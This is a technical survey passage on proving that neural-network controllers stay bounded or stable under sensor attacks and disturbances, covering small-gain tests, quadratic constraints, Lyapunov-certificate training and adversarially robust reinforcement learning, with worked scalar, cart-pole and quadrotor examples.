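If the plant starts at rest, then |y(t)| ≤ ȳ and |u(t)| ≤ ū at every step, under every attack within the bound. A neural network verifier checks the first condition, and checking the second takes only arithmetic.

The proof is by induction. The first reading contains only the sensor error, so it lies within ȳ. Suppose every reading so far has stayed within ȳ. Condition 1 then keeps every action so far within ū. The next reading is the sum of those actions' effect on the plant, which is at most gū, and a new sensor error, which is at most ε. Condition 2 therefore keeps that reading within ȳ as well.

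In the example, the policy never outputs more than 0.3, so ū = 0.3 works for any ȳ, and 0.1 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.7. The reading therefore stays within 0.7 and the state within 0.6. The small-gain test could not prove either bound. If |x| ≤ 0.6, the next state is at most 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.6 in magnitude, which confirms the bound on the state.

With several sensors and actions, ȳ and ū become lists with a separate limit for each entry, and the plant's gain becomes a table of summed responses, one for each pair of signals. Model error adds limits on α and δ and one more inequality of the same kind. The plant's own motion causes no wrapping effect, because the calculation adds up the linear responses over the whole history without redrawing a box around the state. For the same reason, the resulting box of state limits need not be invariant by itself. If the plant rotates its state, a state in a corner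 of the box can move outside it. The system cannot leave the set of states that it can reach from rest with actions and errors within their limits. The theorem assumes a start from rest, and Wang and colleagues note that it extends to other starting states.

The theorem doesn't require a continuous policy. Suppose the policy can output only 0.3 or −0.3, depending on the sign of the reading. Its output jumps at y = 0, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant and the small-gain test doesn't apply. The output limit is still 0.3, so the proof that |x| ≤ 0.6 still holds. Controllers that choose from a fixed list of actions have jumps like this in their output.

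Wang and colleagues also prove that whenever the small-gain conditions hold, some choice of limits satisfies the new theorem. Without model error, setting ȳ = ε/(1 − gγ) and ū = γȳ satisfies both of the new theorem's conditions. The example with the cap shows that the converse is false. In practice, the improvement depends on how tight an output limit the verifier can prove.

### Searching for the limits

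The two conditions can conflict, since a larger ȳ makes condition 2 easier to meet but may let the policy output larger actions. The algorithm starts with a limit of zero on the reading and raises it as needed. Each pass uses the verifier to find the largest action over the current range, then calculates the range of readings that actions up to that size could cause. If the new range fits inside the old one, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it runs another pass with the new range. The passes for the example are as follows.

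| Pass | Tested limit on the reading | Largest action | Resulting limit on the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.132 | 0.364 |
| 4 | 0.364 | 0.218 | 0.537 |
| 5 | 0.537 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The sixth pass returns the limit it started from, which completes the proof. Without the cap, every pass would multiply the limit by 1.2 and add 0.1, so the search would never converge. Wang and colleagues enlarge each new range by one part in a million, so that the search can finish even when the limits converge slowly, and they allow at most 200 passes. The algorithm also stops without a proof if a computed limit exceeds the user's maximum for the state, the reading or the action.

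### Plants that are unstable without control

The calculation so far works only for a plant that settles by itself. In the plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), the effect of one action grows at every step, so the responses add up to infinity and limiting the actions does not limit the state. A pole balanced upright has the same problem.

Wang and colleagues split the policy into a linear part and a remainder:

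π(y) = Ky + π₀(y).

They move the linear part into the plant, where it does the stabilising, and apply the theorem to the combined plant with π₀ as its policy. With K = −0.6, the unstable plant becomes

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − 0.6w(t) + π₀(y(t)).

The error now reaches the state directly, with a peak gain of 1.2, and the remainder reaches it with a peak gain of 2. Suppose that ε = 0.1 and that the network departs from −0.6y by at most 5 percent of |y|. The condition on the reading becomes 0.1 + 0.12 + 2 × 0.05ȳ ≤ ȳ, which holds for ȳ ≥ 0.245. The state then stays within 0.145, compared with 0.12 for the exactly linear policy.

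The paper gives two ways to choose K. If the network is smooth at the target, K can be its slope there, which also shows whether the target is stable without attacks. K can also be the average of the upper and lower slopes from a CROWN-type bound over the range under test, which works even when the loop has no stable resting point. The search uses a default K if the computed one fails to stabilise the plant. When the sensors measure only part of the state, finding any K that works can be NP-hard.

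Splitting can also tighten the bound for a stable plant. Output limits restrict the size of an action but not its direction, so in the earlier example they give |x| ≤ 0.6 both for a policy that pushes the state away from the target and for one that pushes it back. This bound is accurate for the first policy, u = 0.6y with a cap of 0.3. For the second, u = −0.6y with the same cap, moving −0.6y into the plant gives x(t+1) = −0.1x(t) − 0.6w(t), which keeps the state within 0.067 and the readings far too small for the action to reach the cap. After the split, the proof ignores direction only for the remainder π₀, so the bound is tight where the network is nearly linear and loosens as the network becomes more nonlinear.

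### The cart-pole study

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a cart-pole policy with 16 ReLU units in each hidden layer, trained for two million steps. They rewarded the policy for keeping the state and the actions small, to make it more stable in long runs. The attacker could falsify only the reading of the pole's angle, and the requirement limited the true angle. They report all attacks and deviations in units of 0.014 degrees, the largest attack for which the small-gain test succeeded.

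With a permitted deviation of 50 units, or 0.7 degrees, the algorithm certified attacks of up to 5.3 units. The abstract of the 2020 version gives the improvement as 5 times. The small-gain conditions failed for any attack above one unit, so permitting a larger deviation did not help the baseline. The comparison even favoured the baseline, because Wang and colleagues knew of no tight way to compute the Lipschitz constant of the remainder π₀ and estimated it from samples. Sampling can miss the steepest part of a function, so the estimate may be too low and the baseline's figure is not itself a certificate.

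To see how much room the certificate left, they designed an attack. In a linear loop, the deviation at step T is a weighted sum of all earlier errors. If h(k) is the effect of a unit error on the angle k steps later, the worst choice is

w(t) = ε × sign(h(T − t)),

so that every term pushes the same way. Where the response h keeps one sign, as in the stabilised loop x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − 0.6w(t), the attacker holds the error constant. The cart-pole's response oscillates, so the designed error switches sign in time with the loop's own swing and builds up a resonance, much as small pushes at the right moments build up the motion of a playground swing. The formula ignores the remainder π₀, so a stronger attack may exist.

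At an attack level of 5 units, the largest deviation in a million steps of random errors was 5.2 units, and the standard deviation was 1.1. The designed attack reached 31.4 units within 2,500 steps, or 50 seconds. That is about 29 standard deviations from the mean, and someone who had seen only the random run might have put the chance of exceeding even 5.2 units at one in a million. The certificate for attacks of up to 5.3 units also covers this one, so the true worst case lies between 31.4 and 50 units. At attack levels below one unit, there is no measurable gap between the certified limit and the deviation the designed attack produces, but a gap appears at higher levels.

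The largest certified attack is only 0.074 degrees, and the resonance attack tilts the pole by only 0.44 degrees. A 12-bit angle sensor divides a full turn into 4,096 steps of 0.088 degrees, so rounding alone can cause an error of 0.044 degrees. The new certificate covers this error, which the small-gain test does not, but it leaves only 0.03 degrees for an attack. The study shows how much a better description of the network can raise the certified limit, but it doesn't establish that a neural network can balance a pole safely under serious tampering.

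The main comparison also uses a linearised plant, in which sin θ becomes θ. The approximation is good, since the two differ by only about one part in 40,000 at 0.7 degrees, but the proof does not account for the difference. A second experiment is closer to practice, where the equations are unknown. Wang and colleagues ran the nonlinear simulator for 30-step episodes with random actions and fitted a linear model to the data. They then refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data and used the largest change in each coefficient as the limit on model error. With 100 episodes, the certified attacks were close to those for the true linear model. The certificate is statistical, because resampling makes the limit likely to hold but does not guarantee it. They also certified a version of the policy with outputs rounded to discrete levels, which no Lipschitz-based method could handle.

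The proof guarantees boundedness but not stability. Under the capped policy u = 0.6y, for example, any small positive deviation grows by 10 percent a step even without an attack, until the action reaches its cap. The state then approaches 0.6 and stays there. The proof that |x| ≤ 0.6 is correct, even though the controller drives the plant away from its target. Whether this matters depends on whether 0.6 is an acceptable deviation, so the meaning of the result depends largely on the limits on state, reading and action that the user gives the algorithm.

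### Quadratic constraints

Another family of methods keeps more information about the network and can prove stability. These methods use the fact that common activation functions lie between two lines. For instance, relu(z) and tanh(z) always lie between 0 and z. Analysts write these bounds as quadratic inequalities because they combine easily with a quadratic Lyapunov function.

The plant x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) is enough to show the steps. Suppose that there is no attack and that the action always lies between −0.6x and 0, so the policy pushes towards the target or does nothing. In quadratic form,

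q = −u(u + 0.6x) ≥ 0.

Take V = x². Its change over one step is (0.5x + u)² − x² = −0.75x² + ux + u². Adding (5/3)q cancels the term ux and leaves

V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) + (5/3)q = −0.75x² − (2/3)u².

Since q is never negative, V falls by at least 0.75x² at every step, and the state converges to the target. The small-gain product for this policy is still 1.2, which is too large for the small-gain theorem to apply. The quadratic constraint works because it includes the direction in which the policy pushes the state.

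For a whole network, each activation function adds a constraint with its own multiplier. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, search for the multipliers and the Lyapunov function together by semidefinite programming, an optimisation method for matrices. They tighten the constraints by limiting the inputs to the activation functions. If |z| ≤ 0.5, for example, tanh(z) lies between 0.92z and z, a much narrower band than 0 to z. The proof must also show that the state never leaves the region where those limits hold. This gives an ellipsoid from which every trajectory converges to the target. Narrower limits give tighter constraints but confine the ellipsoid to a smaller region, so Yin and colleagues suggest trying several limits.

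Their pendulum example uses a policy with two layers of 32 tanh units and a motor with capped torque. They treat θ − sin θ as a perturbation of at most 8.7 percent of |θ|, a bound that holds for angles up to 0.73 radians (42 degrees). The proof therefore covers the real nonlinear equation over a range far beyond the angles in the cart-pole study.

This framework does not cover a persistent sensor attack, because it requires perturbations to vanish when the signals that drive them vanish, as θ − sin θ does at θ = 0. An attacker's error can stay at full strength even when the plant is at rest.

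Some related methods do allow an outside error but measure it by its total energy. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) defines the gain of a loop as the smallest α for which

Σ|y(t)|² ≤ α² Σ|w(t)|²,

where y is the output of interest and the loop starts at rest. *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization* (2020) uses the small-gain test in the same energy terms. Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, use quadratic constraints to compute limits on the policy's slopes, such that any policy within them keeps the loop stable. This last approach also assumes errors of finite energy, as Wang and colleagues point out.

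An energy gain still bounds the average deviation under a persistent attack. The inequality also holds for sums up to any finite step K, and an error of at most ε per step has energy of at most Kε² by then. The root-mean-square deviation is therefore at most αε, however long the attack lasts. But the inequality allows a single deviation as large as αε√K, which is 200ε after 10,000 steps if α = 2. Bounding the average may be enough for passenger comfort or fuel use, but it does not rule out a single deviation large enough to cause a collision.

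Quadratic constraints do not have to be used this way. The attack bound is itself a quadratic inequality, ε² − w² ≥ 0, and an analyst can add it to the test with its own multiplier to prove that an ellipsoid is invariant. In the scalar example with ε = 0.1, if the action always lies between −0.6y and 0, then

|x(t+1)| ≤ max(0.5|x(t)|, 0.1|x(t)| + 0.06).

From any starting point, the state settles to within 0.067 of the target. Splitting gave the same limit for a single policy, and the limit now holds for every policy in the band.

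### Larger networks and nonlinear plants

The main practical obstacle for quadratic constraints is size, since the matrices grow with the number of neurons. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem to matrices whose size depends on the widths of the last two layers and not on the network's depth. It summarises the earlier layers with fast estimates of Lipschitz constants, while keeping some of the coupling between network and plant. The small-gain test is a special case of its condition. The analysis compares pairs of trajectories instead of measuring distance from a fixed target, which suits networks whose built-in offsets shift or remove the resting point. Comparing a trajectory under attack with one without gives the effect of the attack, but again as an energy gain. For sensor attacks with only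 a per-step limit, the result therefore describes the average effect and not the peak. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) applies quadratic constraints to a different uncertainty, the gap between the plant's modelled and actual response to the controller's actions.

Other work keeps the per-step limit and extends invariant sets to nonlinear plants. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) tests a box of states for continuous-time plants, one face at a time. The box is invariant if, at every point of every face, the state moves inwards or along the face even under the worst allowed disturbance. For the plant dx/dt = x + u, suppose the policy is u = −2y, where y = x + w and |w| ≤ ε. On the face x = r of the box [−r, r], dx/dt is −r − 2w, which is at most −r + 2ε. The opposite face is symmetric, so the box is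 invariant when r is at least 2ε.

By the same calculation, if the r of a larger box shrinks at the rate r − 2ε, the state always stays inside the box and r approaches 2ε. Harapanahalli and colleagues generalise this by showing that one simulated trajectory of the box's faces yields a nested family of boxes that close in on an attracting set. A plant that starts in the largest box therefore returns to the neighbourhood of the smallest, which does not follow from the 2019 theorem. They use CROWN-type lines so that the bounds retain the policy's stabilising effect. To cover sensor errors, they widen the range over which they compute those lines by the size of the error.

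An upright box is often the wrong shape for an invariant set. At the corner where a pendulum's angle and speed are both positive, the angle is increasing, so the state leaves the box. No upright box around the target is therefore invariant unless it has zero width in speed. Harapanahalli and colleagues change coordinates so that the boxes become slanted, and they demonstrate the method on a leader-follower system with eight state variables. The user still has to find a good change of coordinates, and a network trained without regard to invariance may have no suitable set. In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (2024), the designer chooses a flat-sided region first, then trains the network until that region is provably invariant under every allowed disturbance.

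## Training a controller together with a stability certificate

Most of the methods so far try to verify a finished policy, but a proof may not exist or may cover only a small region. Researchers therefore also train a policy and a Lyapunov function together, adjusting both until the function decreases along every trajectory.

Counterexample-guided synthesis trains a controller and its stability certificate together. It usually starts from rough candidates, such as a linear controller for a simplified plant and a quadratic function V. One program searches for states where V does not decrease, and another adjusts the weights of the controller and V to remove those failures. The two alternate until the search finds no more such states. A verifier then checks the final controller and V at every state in a chosen region.

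### The Lyapunov condition with observation error

When the readings are correct, the usual requirement is that V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and satisfies

V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x(t))

for some κ between 0 and 1. V then loses at least a fraction κ of its value at every step, and the state converges to the target.

A persistent attack can always push the scalar loop x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − 0.6w(t) off its target, where V is zero, so the condition needs an allowance s(ε) for the attack:

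V(f(x, π(x + w))) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + s(ε) for every |w| ≤ ε.

Far from the target, the loss of κV(x) outweighs the allowance and V still falls. Close to the target, V may rise, but only by a limited amount. Applying the condition twice gives

V(x(2)) ≤ (1 − κ)²V(x(0)) + (1 − κ)s(ε) + s(ε).

Each further step adds another term to the series 1 + (1 − κ) + (1 − κ)² + …, which never exceeds 1/κ. Hence

V(x(t)) ≤ (1 − κ)^t V(x(0)) + s(ε)/κ.

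The effect of the starting point fades, and V settles to at most s(ε)/κ. In the scalar loop, V = |x| gives |x(t+1)| ≤ 0.5|x(t)| + 0.6ε, so κ = 0.5 and s(ε) = 0.6ε. The eventual bound is therefore 1.2ε, which is the exact worst case. The policies u = −0.2y and u = −2y both have κ = 0.1, with allowances s(ε) of 0.2ε and 2ε, so their bounds are 2ε and 20ε, as before.

The choice of κ affects how tight the bound is. With V = x², κ = 0.5 requires an allowance of 0.72ε². V then settles to at most 1.44ε², so |x| again settles to within 1.2ε. Requiring V to fall faster, with κ = 0.7, raises the allowance to 2.16ε² and loosens the bound on |x| to 1.76ε.

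### The region where the proof holds

The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to the target. Under a persistent attack, its counterpart is the set of starting states from which the system settles within the eventual bound. A verifier can check the Lyapunov condition only over a bounded box B, so the certified region is the set of states in B where V is below some level ρ.

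The proof must show that the next state stays in the box B, as well as that V falls throughout B. Suppose a plant rotates its two-dimensional state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10 percent at each step. Let V be the length of the state, and let B extend 1 unit from the centre in each coordinate. V falls by 10 percent everywhere in B, but the corner (1, 1) moves to (0, 1.27), which is outside B, where nobody has checked that V falls. A motor that reaches its torque limit there could leave the state unable to return. In this example, requiring the next state to stay in B restricts the region to states shorter than 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

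Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, include this requirement in the condition they verify. At every state in B, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls by the required fraction and the next state is in B. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout B and then kept only the largest level set that fitted inside, which in the rotating example contains the states of length less than 1. Requiring V to fall throughout B also made training harder. On a six-variable model of a quadrotor drone, the search kept finding violations of the old condition, so no proof was possible, while training with the new condition produced a controller that passed verification.

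An attack raises the region's inner limit and lowers its outer limit. If false readings can displace the rotating plant's next state by up to δ in any direction, V settles to at most δ/0.1 = 10δ. The next state stays in the box only if 0.9V + δ ≤ 1, so the outer limit is now a length of (1 − δ)/0.9. With δ = 0.05, every state shorter than about 1.06 settles to within 0.5 of the target. At δ = 0.1 the two limits meet at a length of 1, and under a larger attack no state can be certified with this V and this box.

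### A fast search and a slow proof

Yang and colleagues look for violations by projected gradient descent. The program starts from many random states in the box B, moves each one a small step in the direction that makes the violation worse, and returns any state that leaves B to its edge. A GPU can process large batches of states at once. Earlier projects called a complete solver in every training round, which was much slower. Yang and colleagues run the verifier only after training.

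Their training objective counts a violation only inside the region that they hope to certify. It uses

min{ amount by which the condition fails, ρ − V(x) },

which is positive only if the condition fails and V(x) is below ρ. On its own, this objective has a useless solution: if V exceeds ρ almost everywhere, the region is nearly empty and there is nothing left to violate. The designers therefore select states that they want the region to contain and penalise any value of V above ρ at those states. They also write V in a form that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere whatever the weights, so the verifier does not have to check this.

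A gradient-based search can miss small regions where the certificate's conditions are violated, so finding no violations does not prove that none exist. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for a 12-variable quadrotor model with no disturbance. Even after prolonged training, longer searches with more restarts often found new violations, although more than a million simulated trajectories all converged.

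*Neural-NPV Control* (Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues, 2026) does not prove stability. It covers plants whose parameters change, such as a quadrotor in varying wind, and the controller receives the true value of each parameter. In the final search, about 1 percent of a million samples violated the Lyapunov condition, yet every simulated trajectory converged. The controller may work well, but a function that is known to violate the condition does not certify stability. The parameter changes affect the plant itself, and the tests do not include false measurements of the parameters.

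A verifier such as α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound to try to prove the condition at every state in the region. If it fails for one value of ρ, it tries a smaller one. States near the target are difficult even without an attack, because V and its required decrease both approach zero there, so slightly loose bounds can prevent the verifier from proving the decrease. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data*, a 2026 paper, uses a separate local proof for this area. The paper considers noise in the data used to learn the plant, which affects the model, not the sensor readings during operation.

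Li and colleagues leave out the area around the target and prove only that V falls in the band between two levels, c₁ and c₂. They also check that no trajectory leaves through the edge of the box. Every trajectory that starts below c₂ therefore drops below c₁ in finite time and stays there. They use the band to avoid a numerical difficulty, but a proof against a persistent attack has the same form, with c₁ above the eventual bound s(ε)/κ.

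### Output feedback without an attacker

Many systems cannot measure their whole state. Yang and colleagues add an observer, a program that estimates the missing variables from past readings, and train it alongside the policy and V. The certificate then covers both the true state and the estimation error, which doubles the number of variables. They verified a pendulum controller that reads only the angle and has a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. They also verified a controller that maintains a planar quadrotor's height using six lidar distance readings. The proof took 94 seconds for the pendulum and 8.9 hours for the quadrotor.

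These proofs cover a wrong estimate at the start, after which every reading is exact. That differs from a sensor attack, as a quantity x that never changes can show. Suppose the observer corrects its estimate by half the difference between the reading and the estimate. The estimation error e then follows

e(t+1) = 0.5e(t) + 0.5w(t).

With exact readings, the estimation error e halves at every step and shrinks toward zero. If the attacker holds the sensor error w at ε, e approaches ε instead and does not recover. A proof that the system recovers from a bad first estimate does not cover this sustained attack.

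### Training on certified bounds

A policy can satisfy the Lyapunov condition at every state and still take hours to verify. For example, the network relu(y + 1) − relu(y) outputs 1 whenever y is positive, but interval propagation must split the range of y into many small pieces to confirm this, while a network that outputs the constant 1 needs no splitting. Training on individual violations does not distinguish between such networks because their outputs are the same.

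*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains on the verifier's bounds. It divides B into boxes, computes an upper bound on the violation in each, and adjusts the weights to push every bound below zero. After each pass through the data, it halves each unverified box along the coordinate that reduces the training loss most. It also uses a gradient search to find individual violations, because this removes the obvious failures quickly. Final verification starts from the boxes that training produced.

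For the planar quadrotor with lidar, training began with 44,032 boxes and ended with 20.4 million, of which 94 percent needed no further splitting. The final proof took 0.8 hours, compared with 8.9 hours for Yang and colleagues' controller. Without the boxes from training, the verifier had not finished after 12 hours. The certified region had 164 times the volume of the earlier one, but because the region has eight dimensions, it was only 1.9 times as wide if it grew equally in every direction. It still fills only about 0.1 percent of the box the designers chose. With the full state available, the proof time for the six-variable quadrotor fell from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds, and the region's volume grew about 16-fold.

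Shi and colleagues do not model any disturbance. As in the earlier work, their output-feedback proof allows an initial estimation error but assumes exact readings after that. When Li and colleagues repeated Shi and colleagues' training with five random seeds, it produced a verified controller in one of five runs for a cart-pole and two of five for a pendulum with a weak motor. Li and colleagues' own two-stage method, which first estimates the region of attraction and then removes violations, succeeded in all five runs on both systems.

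### Certificates that allow for disturbances

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) adds a disturbance d to the plant's equations of motion. The disturbance may vary with time and state, but its size must stay within a known limit. The control Lyapunov function V must decrease under every permitted disturbance, at every state more than μ from the target.

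The eventual bound can be larger than μ, because the state is only guaranteed to stay within a level set of V that contains the excluded ball. If V = x₁² + 4x₂², the smallest such set is V ≤ 4μ², which extends to a distance of 2μ along the first coordinate. In continuous time, the state cannot leave this set, because V is decreasing on its boundary. A discrete-time proof must also show that a single step from inside the ball cannot jump past the boundary.

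The design of a Lipschitz network keeps its Lipschitz constant within a chosen limit. Limiting the slope of V loses little, because multiplying V by a positive constant leaves its stability proof intact. The limit also gives a bound on the network's curvature, which Wei and colleagues use to check a whole box from its midpoint m. For a smooth function Φ that should be nonnegative, at a displacement v from m,

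Φ(m + v) ≥ Φ(m) + ∇Φ(m)·v − ½H|v|²,

where H limits the curvature. When the box becomes half as wide, the last term shrinks to a quarter, so the bound tightens quickly as the verifier splits boxes. The full condition has kinks where an actuator reaches its limit, so the method uses a modified version of this bound there.

Wei and colleagues tested six systems, from a pendulum to a robot arm with eight state variables. The pendulum's disturbance was an oscillating torque of 0.1 newton-metres plus friction, and μ was 0.3. The certified region covered 72 to 75 percent of the chosen range of states, against 23 percent for a standard linear controller and 29 percent for a neural method from 2019. The condition also covers errors in the plant's equations if there is a proven bound on their size. The disturbances are therefore in the plant or the model, and the policy always reads the true state.

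Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, certify dissipativity, which extends the Lyapunov condition to systems with outside inputs. If d is the disturbance and e is an output that should stay small, one version requires

V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) ≤ γ²|d(t)|² − |e(t)|².

V acts as a store of energy, and the right-hand side, the supply rate, limits how fast the store can fill. Adding up all steps gives

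Σ|e(t)|² ≤ V(x(0)) + γ²Σ|d(t)|²,

so γ is an energy gain. Because such a gain still allows a large deviation at a single step, the certificate has a second condition: if V(x) ≤ ρ, then V is also at most ρ at the next step under every permitted disturbance. This makes the region invariant and bounds the state for as long as the disturbance lasts.

The training loop starts with a controller and a quadratic V from an older design method. In each round, it uses gradients to search for the worst combinations of state and disturbance, and stores them for reuse. Training reduces the violations at those points and at random ones, and a further penalty encourages the region to spread outwards. When the search finds no violations for several rounds, the program simulates trajectories from a larger box and extends the training box to include those that converged. After training, α,β-CROWN tests different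 values of ρ to find the largest region it can verify.

Both experiments use an inverted pendulum. In the first, the disturbance is a torque of up to a tenth of the motor's limit. In the table, "area" means the size of the certified region in angle and speed.

| Method in the torque experiment | Area | Relative to baseline | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 1 | 0.03 |
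| α,β-CROWN, same controller and V | 8.2 | 51.2 | 9 |
| V trained, controller fixed | 10.8 | 67.5 | 36 |
| V and controller trained | 12.5 | 78.1 | 32 |

The baseline replaces the sine function and the torque limit with quadratic constraints. Most of the 78-fold gain comes from checking those functions directly, which enlarges the proved area 51-fold before any training. Training both networks enlarges it by a further factor of 1.5. For the trained pair, the gradient search found no violations in a region of area 13.1, only slightly larger than the proved region, which has area 12.5.

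The energy gain in this experiment is γ = 100, which is a weak requirement. For a persistent disturbance at the full limit of 0.075 newton-metres, it allows a root-mean-square deviation of 7.5, in mixed units of radians and radians per second. The invariance condition provides most of the protection.

In the second experiment, an error in the motor model means that the torque reaching the pendulum may differ from the command by up to 25 percent. The baseline certified an area of 0.80. α,β-CROWN certified 6.0 with the original controller and V, and 8.1 after both were trained. The error disappears when the command is zero, so the pendulum can still converge exactly to its target, which it generally could not do under a persistent sensor attack.

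### From plant disturbances to sensor attacks

The error written as w or d in a theorem can affect the plant's state, the sensor reading, or both. In Wang and colleagues' linear model, one matrix determines how w affects the state and another how it affects the reading. A certificate that covers the effect on the state doesn't automatically cover the effect on the reading, because a false reading reaches the plant through the policy, which can amplify it.

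If the policy has no memory and its Lipschitz constant is L, a reading error of ε changes the action by at most Lε. A proof that tolerates any extra action of size up to δ therefore covers sensor attacks that shift the reading by up to δ/L, provided no other disturbance uses up the allowance. In Wei and colleagues' pendulum example, countering gravity near the upright position takes nearly 10 newton-metres per radian, so L must be at least about 10. When the pendulum is still, the tolerated extra torque is 0.1 newton-metres, which corresponds to a reading error of at most about 0.01 radians, or 0.6 degrees.

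This conversion does not work for Junnarkar and colleagues' controller because it has two internal variables. A false reading changes those variables as well as the current torque, so it also affects later actions. Their theorem places no restriction on how d enters the closed loop, so a designer could add d to the controller's input and repeat the proof, though the published experiments do not do this.

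A designer can also certify the observer first. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers*, a 2026 paper, proves that a neural observer's estimation error eventually stays within a bound when the sensor noise is bounded. In one test, the noise reached 1 percent of the peak reading. The observers estimate the states of two oscillators without controllers, and the paper leaves controlled systems to future work. In a controlled system, a designer could use the observer's bound as ε in the policy's certificate, after checking that the policy's actions keep the system in the region where the bound holds.

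*Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) accounts for sensor error during training. It trains a policy that acts on an uncertain estimate of the state, together with a barrier function, which certifies that the system stays in a chosen set. A Gaussian process, a statistical model fitted to data, estimates this uncertainty, so the result depends on how well that model describes the errors. A barrier function does not show that the state returns to its target.

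Two other certificates concern disturbances to the plant. *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025) bounds how far apart two trajectories can drift under different external inputs, but it does not design a neural controller. *Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient* (2021) presents a certificate learned from sampled trajectories under perturbed dynamics and gives a statistical guarantee.

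### Region size, attack bound and verification time

Certifying a larger region can weaken the proved bound. In the scalar example, suppose the action cannot exceed 0.3 and ε = 0.1. If |x| exceeds 3, the plant's growth is stronger than the largest correction, and the state escapes. From any smaller deviation, the state settles to within 0.12 of the target. A certificate with V = |x| and a single κ cannot prove this for the whole region, because the same κ must hold at the outermost states, where the action barely overcomes the growth. For starting states up to 1, the largest usable κ is 0.26 and the proved bound is 0.23. For starting states up to 2, κ falls to 0.08 and the bound rises to 0.75.

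Using several certificates in sequence recovers the tight bound. The certificate for starting states up to 2 proves that the state falls below 0.8. A second, with κ = 0.35, proves that it then falls below 0.2, where the original κ = 0.5 applies and gives the bound of 0.12. A trained V can also have a shape that fits the whole region better than |x| does.

Verification time rises steeply with the number of variables, which for output feedback include the estimation errors. The table gives the time for the final proof. For Shi and colleagues, this proof uses the boxes from training. Certified regions and hardware differ between the columns, and only the last column includes a disturbance.

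| System | Variables | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 1 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | – | 2.7 s | 14 s |
| Pendulum, angle reading only | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s | – |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 8.5 min |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | – |
| Robot arm | 8 | – | – | 9.5 h |

Wei and colleagues explain part of this growth. With n variables and a bound based only on the slope, making the required precision ten times finer can multiply the number of boxes by 10^n. A curvature bound reduces this factor to 10^(n/2), which for six variables is a thousand instead of a million. For the robot arm, halving the permitted slope of V cut the proof time from 9.5 to 5.1 hours.

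Larger regions also take longer to verify. Li and colleagues certified a much larger cart-pole region than Shi and colleagues, but the proof took 21 hours. They worked in continuous time, which makes verification harder because the verifier has to bound products of V's slope and the plant's motion. For the six-variable quadrotor, 58 hours of computation proved only that one set is invariant.

A direct proof against sensor attacks adds an unknown error for each sensor that the attacker can falsify. If the verifier splits the ranges of these errors as well as those of the states, a system with eight states and eight sensors has 16 variables to split. Splitting only the states keeps the number at eight, but the bounds become looser as ε grows.

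## Training reinforcement learning policies against an adversary

The certificates described so far need equations for the plant that a verifier can bound, and the largest stability proofs cover about eight variables. Reinforcement learning works on much larger plants, such as a simulated four-legged robot with 111 observed variables, because it needs only a simulator to try actions in. Researchers have adapted it to train policies on false readings, producing measured scores and, in a few cases, proofs about single actions.

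### Rewards and values

At each step, the simulator gives a reward r, such as the distance a robot has just walked. The return is the discounted sum r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + …, where the discount factor γ (not a gain here) is slightly below 1. The value V(x) is the expected return from state x, and the action value Q(x, u) is the expected return from x if the policy first takes action u. Both obey the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state.

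Methods that learn action values generally work best with a short list of actions, as Wu and colleagues note, while methods that adjust the policy directly suit continuous actions such as motor torques. The deep Q-network (DQN), in the first group, learns the value Q of each action and picks the action with the highest value. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in the second, runs the current policy, makes the actions that did better than expected more likely, and then discards the data. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also handles continuous actions but stores and reuses its experience, so it needs fewer simulated steps. SAC is off-policy, meaning it can learn from data that older versions of the policy collected.

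### The attacker's learning problem

The standard model behind these algorithms is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues added the set of readings that an attacker may show in each state and called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. The set usually contains every reading within ε of the true state. The next state and the reward still depend on the true state.

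For a fixed policy and a plant without randomness, the value under the worst attack satisfies

V(x) = min over |w| ≤ ε of { r(x, u) + γV(f(x, u)) }, with u = π(x + w).

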